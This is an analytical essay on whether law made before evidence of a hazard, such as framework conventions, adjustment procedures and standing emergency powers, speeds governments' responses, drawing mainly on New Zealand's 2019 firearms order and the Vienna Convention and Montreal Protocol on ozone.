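# Framework Treaties and Standing Emergency Powers: Does Law Made Before the Evidence Speed the Response?

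## What is standing legal machinery, and which delays can it shorten?

Standing legal machinery is law that governments make before a hazard has arrived or been proven, so that an institution has the power and procedure to respond when the evidence comes. It can be international, such as a treaty whose members meet regularly and can tighten its rules by vote, or national, such as a statute that lets a minister restrict a product by order. Its supporters mainly argue that it is faster, since legislatures and treaty conferences can take years while the harm continues. Whether it saves that time depends on which part of the response was slow.

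After the terrorist attack on the Christchurch mosques in 2019, New Zealand restricted military-style semi-automatic weapons under an existing power and then banned them under a new law. The Firearms Safety Authority's *2019 firearms law changes* dates the attack to 15 March and the first restriction to 21 March, 6 days later. The government did not need Parliament for that restriction. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Ban announced for military style semi-automatic weapons* (2019), the Governor-General signed an order under section 74A(c) of the Arms Act 1983, and it came into effect at 3 pm the same day. The full ban required an amendment to the Act, which ministers planned to take through Parliament under urgency. The amendment took effect on 12 April, 28 days after the attack, according to the New Zealand Customs Service's *Changes to the Arms Act 1983* (2019).

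The order saved 22 days, but it was weaker than the statute. It only moved the weapons into a class that needed a special licence endorsement, while the statute prohibited them. Four weeks is quick for a legislature, so the same power would have saved more time with a slower one.

### The legal instruments

Treaty names follow no strict pattern, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that an instrument's title normally has no overriding legal effect, so the definitions here go by function. A **framework convention** is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and a way of making further rules, and leaves binding controls to later agreements. A **protocol** is a separate treaty, made under a framework convention, that sets specific obligations. For example, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985 and, under it, the Montreal Protocol on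 ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987. The United Nations says protocols of this kind offer "a more simplified and accelerated treaty-making process". It cites the two ozone treaties as its example but does not compare them with a slower treaty, so the claim that this process is faster still needs testing.

An **amendment** is a change to a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, and in many countries the government must first win a vote in parliament. An amendment that negotiators agree on in a week can therefore take years to gain legal effect.

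Treaty drafters have found ways around that wait. An **adjustment**, under the Montreal Protocol, is a change to the controls on already listed substances that binds all parties without ratification. **Tacit acceptance** is a rule that fixes the length of the wait in advance, so that a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object or opt out. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses it in the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). According to IMO's *Conventions*, a change to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted two years after governments receive it, unless more than a third of them object or the objectors own at least half the world's merchant tonnage. IMO's safety committee may set a different period of at least one year.

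**Standing authority** is legal power that an institution already holds when the evidence of a hazard arrives, such as the power in section 74A(c) of the Arms Act. An **emergency power** is standing authority to act at once, with the usual procedure shortened or postponed. For example, a government might issue a binding rule first and consult the public afterwards. The **trigger** is the finding or event that the law requires before anyone may use a power. For example, the International Health Regulations are the binding rules on disease outbreaks. Under them, the head of the World Health Organization must judge that an outbreak meets set criteria before declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm.

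A trigger written before the hazard is clear can be wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that was vetoed. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure covers only that run and leaves out the research behind it, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap. Writing the threshold into statute would still have been a problem, because changing it takes a new bill, whereas an agency can revise its own definition much sooner.

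### Five stages of a response

The **response lag** is the time from a specified piece of evidence to a specified action. It has five stages, and law made in advance can affect each one.

| Stage | What advance law can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and reporting | Oblige companies, laboratories or states to report by a deadline, and protect the people who do | Reveal a hazard that nobody measures |
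| Assessing | Set up and pay for an expert body with a right to the data | Shorten an experiment or an incubation period |
| Deciding | Name the decision-maker, fix meeting dates, replace unanimity with a majority vote | Supply the will to act |
| Giving the decision legal force | Remove or shorten ratification, consultation or passage through parliament | Guarantee that courts will uphold the measure |
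| Carrying it out | Pay for stocks, staff and rehearsals beforehand | Convert a factory overnight |

Standing legal machinery acts most directly on the stage at which a policy gains legal force. In New Zealand, an order under the existing power took hours, and the new law took a further 22 days. The order also let officials start carrying out the policy early. The New Zealand Government's *Arms Amendment Regulations 2019* (2019), which came into force at the same hour as the order, gave licensed dealers until 8 April, four days before the ban took effect, to record the reclassified weapons on their books.

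Standing law shortens the deciding stage less reliably. Congress often gives a United States agency the power to write rules and leaves the agency to decide when to use it. *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020), published in The Regulatory Review, puts the median time from statute to rule at just over a year for narrow delegations and many years for broad ones. Agencies issue rules much faster under an express instruction than under a general permission. The analysis measures time from the statute, whereas a response lag is measured from evidence of a hazard, and Congress may well reserve express instructions for matters it finds urgent or simple. Even so, the finding is awkward for anyone who wants to prepare for an unknown hazard, because that calls for broad powers.

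Shortening one stage speeds up the whole response only if other stages have to wait for it. Suppose states agree to ban a refrigerant and ratification takes 18 months (the numbers here are invented). Manufacturers need 30 months to redesign their products and re-equip their factories, but they start on the day of the agreement because they expect the ban. The last factory converts in month 30, a year after ratification ends, so abolishing ratification would save no time.

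The answer changes if no firm will begin the last part of the conversion until the ban binds. Let R be the months ratification takes, C the months the whole conversion takes, and W the months its last part takes. Conversion then ends in month max(C, R + W), so abolishing ratification saves max(0, R + W − C) months.

| Invented case (R = 18, C = 30) | W | End with ratification | End without it | Months saved |
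|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms do all the work in anticipation | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Firms design early but delay buying machinery | 18 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Firms do nothing until the ban binds | 30 | 48 | 30 | 18 |

The same legal reform can save a year and a half or no time at all, depending on whether manufacturers believed the announcement. R is the number of months between a treaty amendment's adoption and its entry into force. To work out how much R delayed the response, one also has to know what firms were doing during those months.

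An announcement without legal force can make matters worse, because buyers who know that a ban is coming have a reason to hurry. In the statement that Scoop reproduces as *NZ bans military style semi-automatics and assault rifles*, the New Zealand government said it had acted at once, while officials drafted the legislation, to restrict stockpiling. Everything else there had to wait for legal force, so the standing power saved the full 22 days.

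### Acting sooner and acting on weaker evidence

An institution may act earlier because it has fewer steps to complete after the same evidence, or because the law has lowered the standard of proof and it can act on weaker evidence. These two causes look the same if we compare only dates. If a regulator used to ban a chemical two years after firm proof of harm and now bans it two years before such proof, the ban comes four years earlier, but possibly none of that change came from quicker procedure.

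The well-known 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development supports the lower standard. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002) found this weak version of the precautionary principle sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article otherwise sceptical of precaution as a guide to policy.

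A lower standard of proof leads to more action against hazards that turn out to be harmless, while faster procedure does not do so by itself if it only removes idle time. If the delay would have brought better evidence, faster procedure also means deciding with less evidence, and its effect becomes hard to separate from that of a lower standard. A framework convention may both lower the standard and speed up procedure, since it can commit states to a subject while the science is unsettled and then give them a quicker way to agree on controls. Any claim that a convention sped up the response has to start with what the negotiators knew when they acted.

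### Building early as an option

The argument for making law before the evidence is an argument about insurance. Building the machinery pays if

p × D × H > B + M,

where p is the chance that someone will need it, D the days it would save, H the harm per day of delay, B the cost of building and maintaining it, and M the expected cost of misuse. With invented numbers, take a 5 per cent chance of need, 20 days saved and harm of $30 million a day. The left side comes to $30 million. If building costs $10 million and the expected cost of misuse is another $10 million, the power is worth having. Cut the days saved to 10 and the left side falls to $15 million, and it is not.

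D deserves the most attention because it is the quantity advocates most often assume. It is zero when another stage limits the speed of the response, as with the invented refrigerant, or when the holder of a power declines to use it. If the hazard grows, multiplying days by a constant daily harm understates the benefit. For example, if cases in an outbreak double every five days, stopping it ten days sooner leaves a quarter as many.

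The underlying idea comes from the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that there is a value in holding off an irreversible act, such as building on wild land, when better information is on its way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in two periods. The owner of the land chooses now whether to develop it, and development is permanent. Let B₁(0) be this period's benefit from leaving the land alone. Next period's benefit is B₂(0, θ) if the land is still wild and B₂(1, θ) if someone has developed it, where θ is an unknown that becomes known only at the start of that period. An owner who waits and then chooses can expect

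B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. An owner who leaves the land alone now, but settles next period's use in advance on today's averages, can expect only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The expected value of choosing after learning the outcome is never less than that of the best choice made beforehand (by Jensen's inequality), and the difference is the option value. Suppose developed land will yield 60 for certain, while wild land will prove to be worth either 100 or 0 with equal chances. An owner who must choose now develops the land, since 60 is more than wild land's average of 50. An owner who waits to learn what wild land is worth gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80. The option to wait is worth 20.

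Fisher concludes that the chance to postpone has value only because the owner will learn something by waiting and can still choose afterward. A government likewise needs both monitoring and legal power. A ministry with sweeping emergency powers and no reporting system will not know when to use them, and a good surveillance network can do little if no one has authority to act on its findings. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the 1974 model deals with information that arrives whatever the owner does. Legal machinery can also produce information that would not otherwise exist, by imposing a duty to report.

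The analogy is imperfect because Arrow and Fisher's owner keeps the option by not acting, whereas a government has to build its option. Sunstein (2006) accordingly wrote in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should purchase an option to prevent it later. Such a purchase can be a bad one, and law is hard to undo, so the reasoning that favours early powers also counts against early detail. Fagan and Khan, surveying work on the timing of legal rules, cite a model in which lawmakers gain by waiting when the costs of lawmaking are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain and a rule's immediate benefits are small. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American attempt to regulate home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.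 A framework convention is a compromise that builds the institutions early and leaves the controls until later.

Winter and Bullock apply the strongest form of the option argument to AI. They want governments to gather information, hire experts and acquire flexible powers now, and to hold off on heavy restrictions until the need is clear. Because AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, they think governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation, even if the money for a given measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. This follows if B is the only large cost and D is above zero. The argument is weakest on M, as they recognise. As reported in the newsletter Import AI, they decline to recommend a massive expansion of emergency authorities, because they see a significant risk that governments would use them to take control of AI development.

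Two studies give some evidence of how large M is. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) collected 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. *Emergencies* (2021), a statistical study, found that more people died in natural disasters of a given severity where the constitution's emergency provisions gave the executive more advantages. The explanation favoured in the study is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. The correlation might also arise if badly run states tend to have strong executives, but it is hardly what one would expect if emergency powers reliably made responses usefully faster.

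### Measuring a saving

Nobody can observe the same emergency twice, with and without the machinery. Three comparisons come close enough to be useful.

The tightest comparison is between two legal routes used at the same meeting. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, for instance, can adopt an adjustment and an amendment together. The evidence and the delegates are the same, so the gap between the dates of legal effect comes largely from the procedure. The comparison measures the time needed to give a decision legal force, but does not show whether industry was waiting for it. The two decisions also differ in content, since new substances can be added only by amendment. A state may be slow to ratify an amendment because it dislikes the new control.

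Another approach compares one institution before and after a reform, as with the ship safety treaty SOLAS. IMO reports that governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, and that none gained enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the later tacit acceptance procedure, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The 1974 convention incorporated the old amendments, so the comparison is between a fixed wait and the wait for a whole new treaty. Reforms also tend to follow the worst failures, so some recovery would probably have come anyway, but the contrast in shipping is too large for that to explain all of it.

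The remaining method compares similar hazards with and without machinery. It is the only one of the three that can cover all five stages, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. The usual mistake is to assume that a government without a power waits until it has one. In early November 2020 the Danish government, fearing a mutated coronavirus, ordered a cull of all the country's farmed mink without legal authority. By 11 November at least 10 million animals had been slaughtered under the order, which the government had since withdrawn as unlawful (Buttler, 2020, *Denmark’s mink-cull law is dead*). Parliament supplied a legal basis on 21 December (Wenande, 2020, *Government lands contentious mink law*). It would be wrong to count the weeks before that vote as a delay caused by the missing power, because most of those 10 million mink were dead more than a month earlier. The gap in the law instead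 made the cull unlawful and brought a political crisis.

Selection distorts all such comparisons. States sign a convention more readily when a hazard has few producers and affordable substitutes, and they would have dealt with such a hazard faster under any procedure. States that already worry about a hazard are also more likely to build legal machinery against it, and they would respond quickly even without a statute. Both tendencies make the machinery look more effective than it is. But the bias can also run the other way. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the constitutions of countries prone to natural disasters allow less discretionary power in emergencies, while those of richer countries and countries with a recent coup allow more. Countries with the most practice at disasters may respond quickly for reasons that have little to do with emergency law, and their speed would make emergency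 powers look less effective in a simple comparison.

The choice of dates can distort a lag as badly as the choice of cases. A lag could end when a rule is announced, when it takes legal effect or when the last factory complies, and these dates are sometimes years apart. The starting point is more open to dispute. States adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after chemists first proposed that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone and a little over two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. An advocate could correctly cite either interval. The sections below therefore give the starting evidence and the final action for each lag, with a second starting date where the starting evidence is in dispute.

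## Did the Vienna Convention bring the Montreal Protocol forward?

The ozone treaties are the best-known evidence that a framework convention speeds up later action. States adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without any controls on chemicals. Thirty months later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. The short gap does not prove that the convention helped, because in that time scientists also reported the Antarctic ozone hole, an American court set a deadline for domestic rules, and the largest producer of the chemicals stopped opposing international controls.

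### From a hypothesis to a framework

The chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine that manufacturers put into spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and each atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

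Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could demonstrate this in the laboratory, but *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) points out that nobody had seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer itself.

Some governments acted alone on that evidence. In the late 1970s, US regulators banned CFC sprays except for a few essential uses, and Canada and Sweden took similar steps, according to *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a summary on the blog Monotonous Menagerie of a chapter by the policy scholar Edward Parson. Sprays were easy to restrict because regulators considered them frivolous. Jehn (2026) lists Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States as countries that regulated before any global agreement, mainly because their citizens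 were worried.

International work took place through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), whose Governing Council set up an expert committee, the Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, on 25 May 1977. In April 1980 the Council recommended that governments cut their use of the two most common CFCs and stop adding production capacity. On 26 May 1981 it decided to start work on a global framework convention. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) gives the dates of the drafting meetings, which began in Stockholm in January 1982 with a text from Finland, Norway and Sweden. The group met for 42 days over seven meetings in three years. Experts or observers from 50 states attended at least one meeting.

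Governments were negotiating over a forecast of ozone loss that had changed direction twice in about ten years. In *Facing a Distant Threat*, his opening speech to the Vienna conference as UNEP's executive director, Tolba (1985) described near-doomsday forecasts in the 1970s, milder ones after them, and then a new theory of "chlorine catastrophe", in which ozone loss accelerates once chlorine passes a critical level. He acknowledged that nobody had yet recorded a statistically significant loss of total ozone.

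### What the convention contains

Thirty-six states took part in the conference that adopted the convention on 22 March 1985. Article 2 sets out a general duty to take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm the ozone layer or are likely to (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). Parties must adopt laws or policies to limit such activities "should it be found" that they have or are likely to have adverse effects. That wording resembles a trigger, but the convention doesn't say who makes the finding or what measures must follow.

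The other duties are more concrete. Parties must cooperate in research, monitor the ozone layer, share data and report on what they have done. Two annexes set out the research topics and the kinds of information to exchange, including figures on production and the cost of substitutes.

The convention also creates institutions and rules for making more law. A Conference of the Parties reviews the science and may adopt protocols if members have had the text for six months. A secretariat serves the meetings, and UNEP filled that role in the interim. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment to the convention, and two-thirds can amend a protocol, but either change then needs ratification. Annexes can deal only with scientific, technical and administrative matters, and they follow an easier rule known as tacit acceptance, under which they take effect after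 six months for every party that has not opted out.

The Vienna Convention does not limit any chemical. One annex lists the main CFCs, along with methane, carbon dioxide and water vapour, as substances that scientists thought could alter the ozone layer.

### The controls that failed in 1985

Negotiators had tried to include controls. In April 1983 they could not agree on whether protocols were necessary, so they left every reference to one in brackets to mark the text as undecided, according to UNEP's record of the meeting. Later that year the drafting group took up a proposal from Finland, Norway and Sweden to control CFCs. By its last meeting, in January 1985, the group was considering two incompatible plans.

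The Toronto group, six countries including Canada and the United States, proposed that each state choose one of four roughly equivalent controls, which would mainly have restricted CFCs in sprays. The European Economic Community (EEC) wanted a cap on CFC production capacity. The American expert objected that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The European expert replied that the Toronto group's proposal amounted to a short-term ban on sprays and did nothing about long-term growth.

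Each side was right to criticize the other's plan. Tolba told the drafting group that spray uses of the two most common CFCs had fallen by 51 per cent since 1976 while other uses had grown substantially, and that production of the two had risen by about 7 per cent in 1983. A ban on sprays would not have covered the uses that were growing, and a high ceiling would have allowed several more years of growth. Each side had also proposed roughly what it already did at home, so neither would have had to change much if its own plan had been adopted.

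Both sides brought science to support their plans. Canada's expert said that even a 2.5 per cent loss of ozone could add 5 million cases of skin cancer a year. The European chemical manufacturers' federation presented a model in which the threat was distant and a capacity ceiling would contain it. The federation was an interested party, but in January 1985 nobody had the observations to refute its model. The drafting group sent both plans to Vienna as alternative texts, and the conference could not choose between them.

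The conference adopted a resolution to continue the talks instead of agreeing on controls. It asked UNEP's executive director to convene a new working group on a CFC protocol and called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls. It also authorised him to hold a diplomatic conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". The work was to proceed without waiting for the convention to enter into force.

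According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student paper that draws on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the protocol, the United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment. European industry opposed it, and many governments were at best unenthusiastic. Japan stated for the record that governments should wait for the next scientific review before deciding whether to continue.

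### From the ozone hole to the protocol

In May 1985, two months after the conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The foreword to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) credits this discovery and the 1974 hypothesis with prompting both treaties. The discovery cannot have prompted the convention, because states had adopted it before the paper came out.

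Existing theory did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole. Models of the Molina and Rowland reactions forecast a gradual loss spread over the globe and concentrated high in the stratosphere. The Antarctic loss was sudden, seasonal and lower down, and some scientists suspected unusual air movements or solar activity rather than CFCs.

Formal talks on the protocol resumed in Geneva in December 1986, 19 months after the paper. The United States now wanted an early freeze on emissions, followed by a cut of about 95 per cent. According to a newspaper report attached to Tolba's speech, the EEC had previously accepted only a limit on production at 30 per cent above current levels, and now offered to freeze two of the five important CFCs. American officials complained that the EEC's delegates lacked enough authority to negotiate details. The talks continued in February 1987, and a third session ran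 from 27 to 30 April (UNEP, *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1987). Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

When countries signed the protocol, scientists had not firmly attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. A research expedition was still flying aircraft over Antarctica that month and released its first findings two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large NASA-led scientific review, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also thinned over the northern mid-latitudes. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, also dates major changes in scientific understanding to after the protocol's adoption. The protocol's first cuts were therefore based on the general theory, forecasts and a hole that scientists had not yet explained. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction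 to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, agree that the proof was not yet conclusive.

The intervals between the main events were as follows.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CFC hypothesis, June 1974 | Protocol adopted, 16 September 1987 | About 13 years |
| UNEP decision to draft a convention, 26 May 1981 | Convention adopted, 22 March 1985 | 3 years 10 months |
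| Convention adopted, 22 March 1985 | Protocol adopted, 16 September 1987 | 2 years 6 months |
| Antarctic ozone paper, May 1985 | Protocol adopted, 16 September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
| Protocol adopted, 16 September 1987 | Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988 | 6 months |
| Protocol adopted, 16 September 1987 | Convention in force, 22 September 1988 | 1 year |

### What already existed when the hole appeared

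One argument for the convention is that by May 1985 governments had already authorised talks, set a target date and gathered diplomats who knew the subject. A shared scientific committee was at work, and UNEP was ready to run the meetings. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that the Vienna resolution made immediate action possible. DeSombre makes the broader claim that the convention-and-protocol structure produced a stronger and earlier agreement than if negotiations had begun only once states could agree on serious controls.

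The last row of the table rules out one version of this argument, that the convention's binding duties or its own procedures brought the protocol forward. The convention needed 20 ratifications and entered into force on 22 September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol, so its duties bound nobody during the negotiations. The Conference of the Parties, which holds the power to adopt protocols, first met in April 1989. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol at a separate diplomatic conference, which the Vienna resolution had authorised. Under the convention's own procedure, they could not have adopted it before the autumn of 1988, so on paper that route was slower.

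The resolution could still have saved time without the convention's legal force. It gave UNEP a mandate two months before the hole became public, and governments met the target date. But without the resolution, a new mandate would probably have come within months, or somewhat later if UNEP's Governing Council had not been due to meet. The Council had launched the first negotiations on its own authority in 1981 and renewed them every year until 1984. The case for new talks was also much stronger after May 1985 than it had been in March, when reluctant governments had still let the resolution pass.

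The evidence on whether the same negotiators worked on both agreements is mixed. Winfried Lang of Austria presided at Vienna and went on to chair the protocol talks, but the American team was largely new. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, testified that the Secretary of State made him chief negotiator in 1985, while The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) dates his appointment to the summer of 1986. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), the chief American negotiator for the article on controls recalls first attending a session in April 1987, only five months before the signing. Long experience of the Vienna talks was therefore not essential for negotiating the hardest part of the text.

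The shared science owed little to the convention. UNEP's expert committee dated from 1977. Under the Vienna resolution, negotiators were to take account of a 1985 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization, which must already have been under way. The secretariat also owed little to the convention, since UNEP had organised the talks for years before the convention named it interim secretariat.

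The convention probably did save some drafting. By March 1985 governments had settled how to vote, how to amend a protocol, how to handle disputes and how the EEC could join alongside its member states. These points had caused trouble. Sixteen delegations formally regretted the lack of compulsory dispute settlement, and the United States attached its own reading of the voting rules. With those arguments over, the Montreal negotiators could spend their time on controls, trade and the position of developing countries.

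DeSombre compares a framework with a world in which states start talking only when they are ready to act. In fact they had started in 1982, and controls were on the agenda by late 1983, well before any convention existed. Starting early may well have helped, because by 1985 each side knew the other's objections. But the Council's 1981 decision began that process, and it could have begun negotiations on a single treaty with controls instead. A framework's specific contribution is to let governments keep what they have agreed when the rest fails. In March 1985, this allowed the institutions to survive a deadlock over sprays and capacity.

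The deadlock may have been lucky, because a protocol in 1985 would have been a compromise between a ban on sprays and a ceiling well above production at the time. Governments might then have waited for evidence that the compromise had failed before doing more. If so, the framework helped by delaying controls until governments would accept stronger ones, rather than by speeding them up.

### American law and the chemical industry

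The United States also had a domestic law that predated the evidence. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that, in the agency head's judgment, might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health or welfare. The agency did not need proof of damage. Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the wording compelled regulation by default under scientific uncertainty.

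The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 1980 that it was considering broader limits on CFCs, but then did little to pursue them. In late 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make it act. The resulting court timetable required EPA to propose rules by May 1987, or explain why none were necessary, and to make a final decision by November 1987.

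The court timetable and the Vienna resolution both set 1987 as the target, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects. The court's deadline had more force, since EPA had to answer to a judge for missing it, while the resolution's target applied only "if possible". EPA's final rule cannot have caused the protocol, because it came 11 months later, in August 1988, and wrote the protocol's schedule into American law. But the prospect of a rule could have affected the negotiations, and it mattered most to companies.

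According to DeSombre, American producers supported international controls because they expected domestic limits in any case and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Their trade body, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, came out for international controls in 1986, as did DuPont, the largest producer. Makers of substitutes also stood to gain from worldwide demand.

The availability of substitutes is harder to date. Jehn writes that the big producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont was well placed to sell them. DeSombre traces the search back to the American rules of the 1970s, but notes that when negotiations began, no replacement was readily apparent and any was likely to be expensive. Both accounts can be right if companies had candidates in the laboratory but would not pay for factories until they expected a ban. The invented refrigerant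 in the previous section raised the same problem, because the saving depended on whether manufacturers believed the announcement.

A comparison with Europe suggests that the Vienna Convention was not itself the announcement that American producers believed. European producers faced the same convention, the same resolution and the same ozone hole, but no court deadline. They moved later, and the EEC was still offering only a partial freeze in December 1986. Other differences, including European firms' wish to use their spare capacity and the difficulty of agreeing a position among 12 governments, could also explain some of the delay. Still, the country with the strongest domestic pressure moved first, as one would expect if American law mattered more to industry than the convention did.

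In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol mainly by countries' payoffs. The skin cancers avoided were worth so much more to the United States than the cost of replacing CFCs that cutting CFC use made sense even if no other country did. The protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty then gave others a reason to join. On this account, the agreement came from incentives, some of them written into the protocol itself, and a preparatory treaty does little except provide a place to meet.

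If American law explains the timing, then a law written before there was proof still brought the Protocol forward. That supports standing authority in general but weakens the case for the framework convention. It is also a weak example of speed, since turning the 1977 statute into a rule on CFCs took 11 years and a lawsuit.

### The ozone hole and the scientists

Many popular accounts credit the discovery of the ozone hole for the Montreal Protocol. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes disappointment that the Vienna Convention contained no controls, followed by the discovery, which spurred governments to agree to the protocol.

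Benedick, who helped negotiate the protocol, disagreed. In writing he drew on for a 2001 address to American physicists, he called science the indispensable element in the protocol, but he meant the underlying theory and the international assessments. In his memoir he plays down the ozone hole because nobody could yet say what had caused it. He had some interest in presenting his treaty as the result of foresight rather than a reaction to a scare, but the evidence available in September 1987 supports him on the narrow point that the hole did not prove the theory.

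The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* that although delegates formally set the ozone hole aside, it changed which arguments sounded reasonable. Before May 1985, a European delegate could call the danger distant and ask for more research, and the chemical manufacturers' model had given governments a reason to do so that January. Afterward, the same request seemed reckless because the ozone layer had just surprised everyone. Litfin's explanation is difficult to test because the effect she describes leaves few traces in official records. It fits the European shift between January 1985 and December 1986, but American pressure and the new scientific assessment could also explain that shift.

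Peter Haas, another political scientist, credits people more than events, in particular an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in the United States government and UNEP who shared an understanding of the problem and persuaded others to accept it. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) stresses authoritative scientific assessments, which narrowed what governments could plausibly dispute, and institutions that could adapt the rules afterwards. Both explanations depend on standing bodies in which experts meet and write joint reports, but not on the Vienna Convention in particular, because UNEP's committee was already eight years old when states adopted the Convention.

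DeSombre gives the treaty structure the most direct credit for the timing, but even she warns against generalising from the ozone case. She notes that the chemicals were few and man-made, that scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly quickly, and that the producers' interests came to align with a phase-out. Where a hazard lacks those features, a framework convention may have no response to speed up, as some later treaties suggest.

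### How much time could it have saved?

Estimating how much time the convention saved requires a date on which governments would have adopted a protocol without it. The lowest defensible estimate is that it saved no time. Formal talks on the text resumed only in December 1986, when the EEC still lacked a common position. If governments' willingness to agree set the pace, a mandate that arrived a year later would not have delayed the protocol, because the decisive bargaining would still have taken place in 1987.

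To estimate an upper limit on the time the convention saved, suppose that governments had started with no preparatory work in May 1985, when the Antarctic paper appeared, and that a complete treaty with controls had taken as long as the convention did, 3 years and 10 months. They would have finished in March 1989, 18 months after the protocol was signed. This tends to overstate the saving for two reasons. The convention's drafting group met for only 42 days over three years, and a more alarmed group would have met more often. The Ozone Trends Panel would also have reported during the talks, in March 1988, and its findings would have sped them up. But a treaty that had to settle both institutions and controls might have taken longer than one that settled only institutions, so 18 months is a rough limit.

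The calculation also counts everything UNEP had done since 1977 as an effect of the convention. If the expert committee and the early drafting meetings had gone ahead and only the convention and its resolution had failed in March 1985, negotiators would have needed a new mandate and had to repeat some arguments over voting and disputes. That suggests a delay of months at most, and perhaps none. The evidence therefore allows a saving of anywhere from nothing to about 18 months, more likely in the lower half of that range.

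## How does the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure work, and how much time does it save?

Estimating how the Vienna Convention affected timing requires guessing what would have happened without it. The time saved by the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure can be measured more firmly, because the protocol's members have several times adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. Adjustments need no ratification, and those adopted at the London, Copenhagen and Montreal meetings of the 1990s took legal effect 9 to 17 months before the amendments did.

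### From expert assessment to binding rule

Article 2(9) of the protocol, in the current wording printed in *The Ozone Treaties*, sets out the adjustment procedure. Parties must base any adjustment on the assessments required by Article 6, which has them review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. This is a weak trigger, because an assessment must exist but need not reach any particular finding. In practice, the parties always have a fairly recent expert report to argue from.

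A party that wants a change submits a proposal, which the Secretariat must send to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. The 1987 text required two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large industrial consumers could block an adjustment. The London Amendment of 1990, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), replaced the consumption test. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

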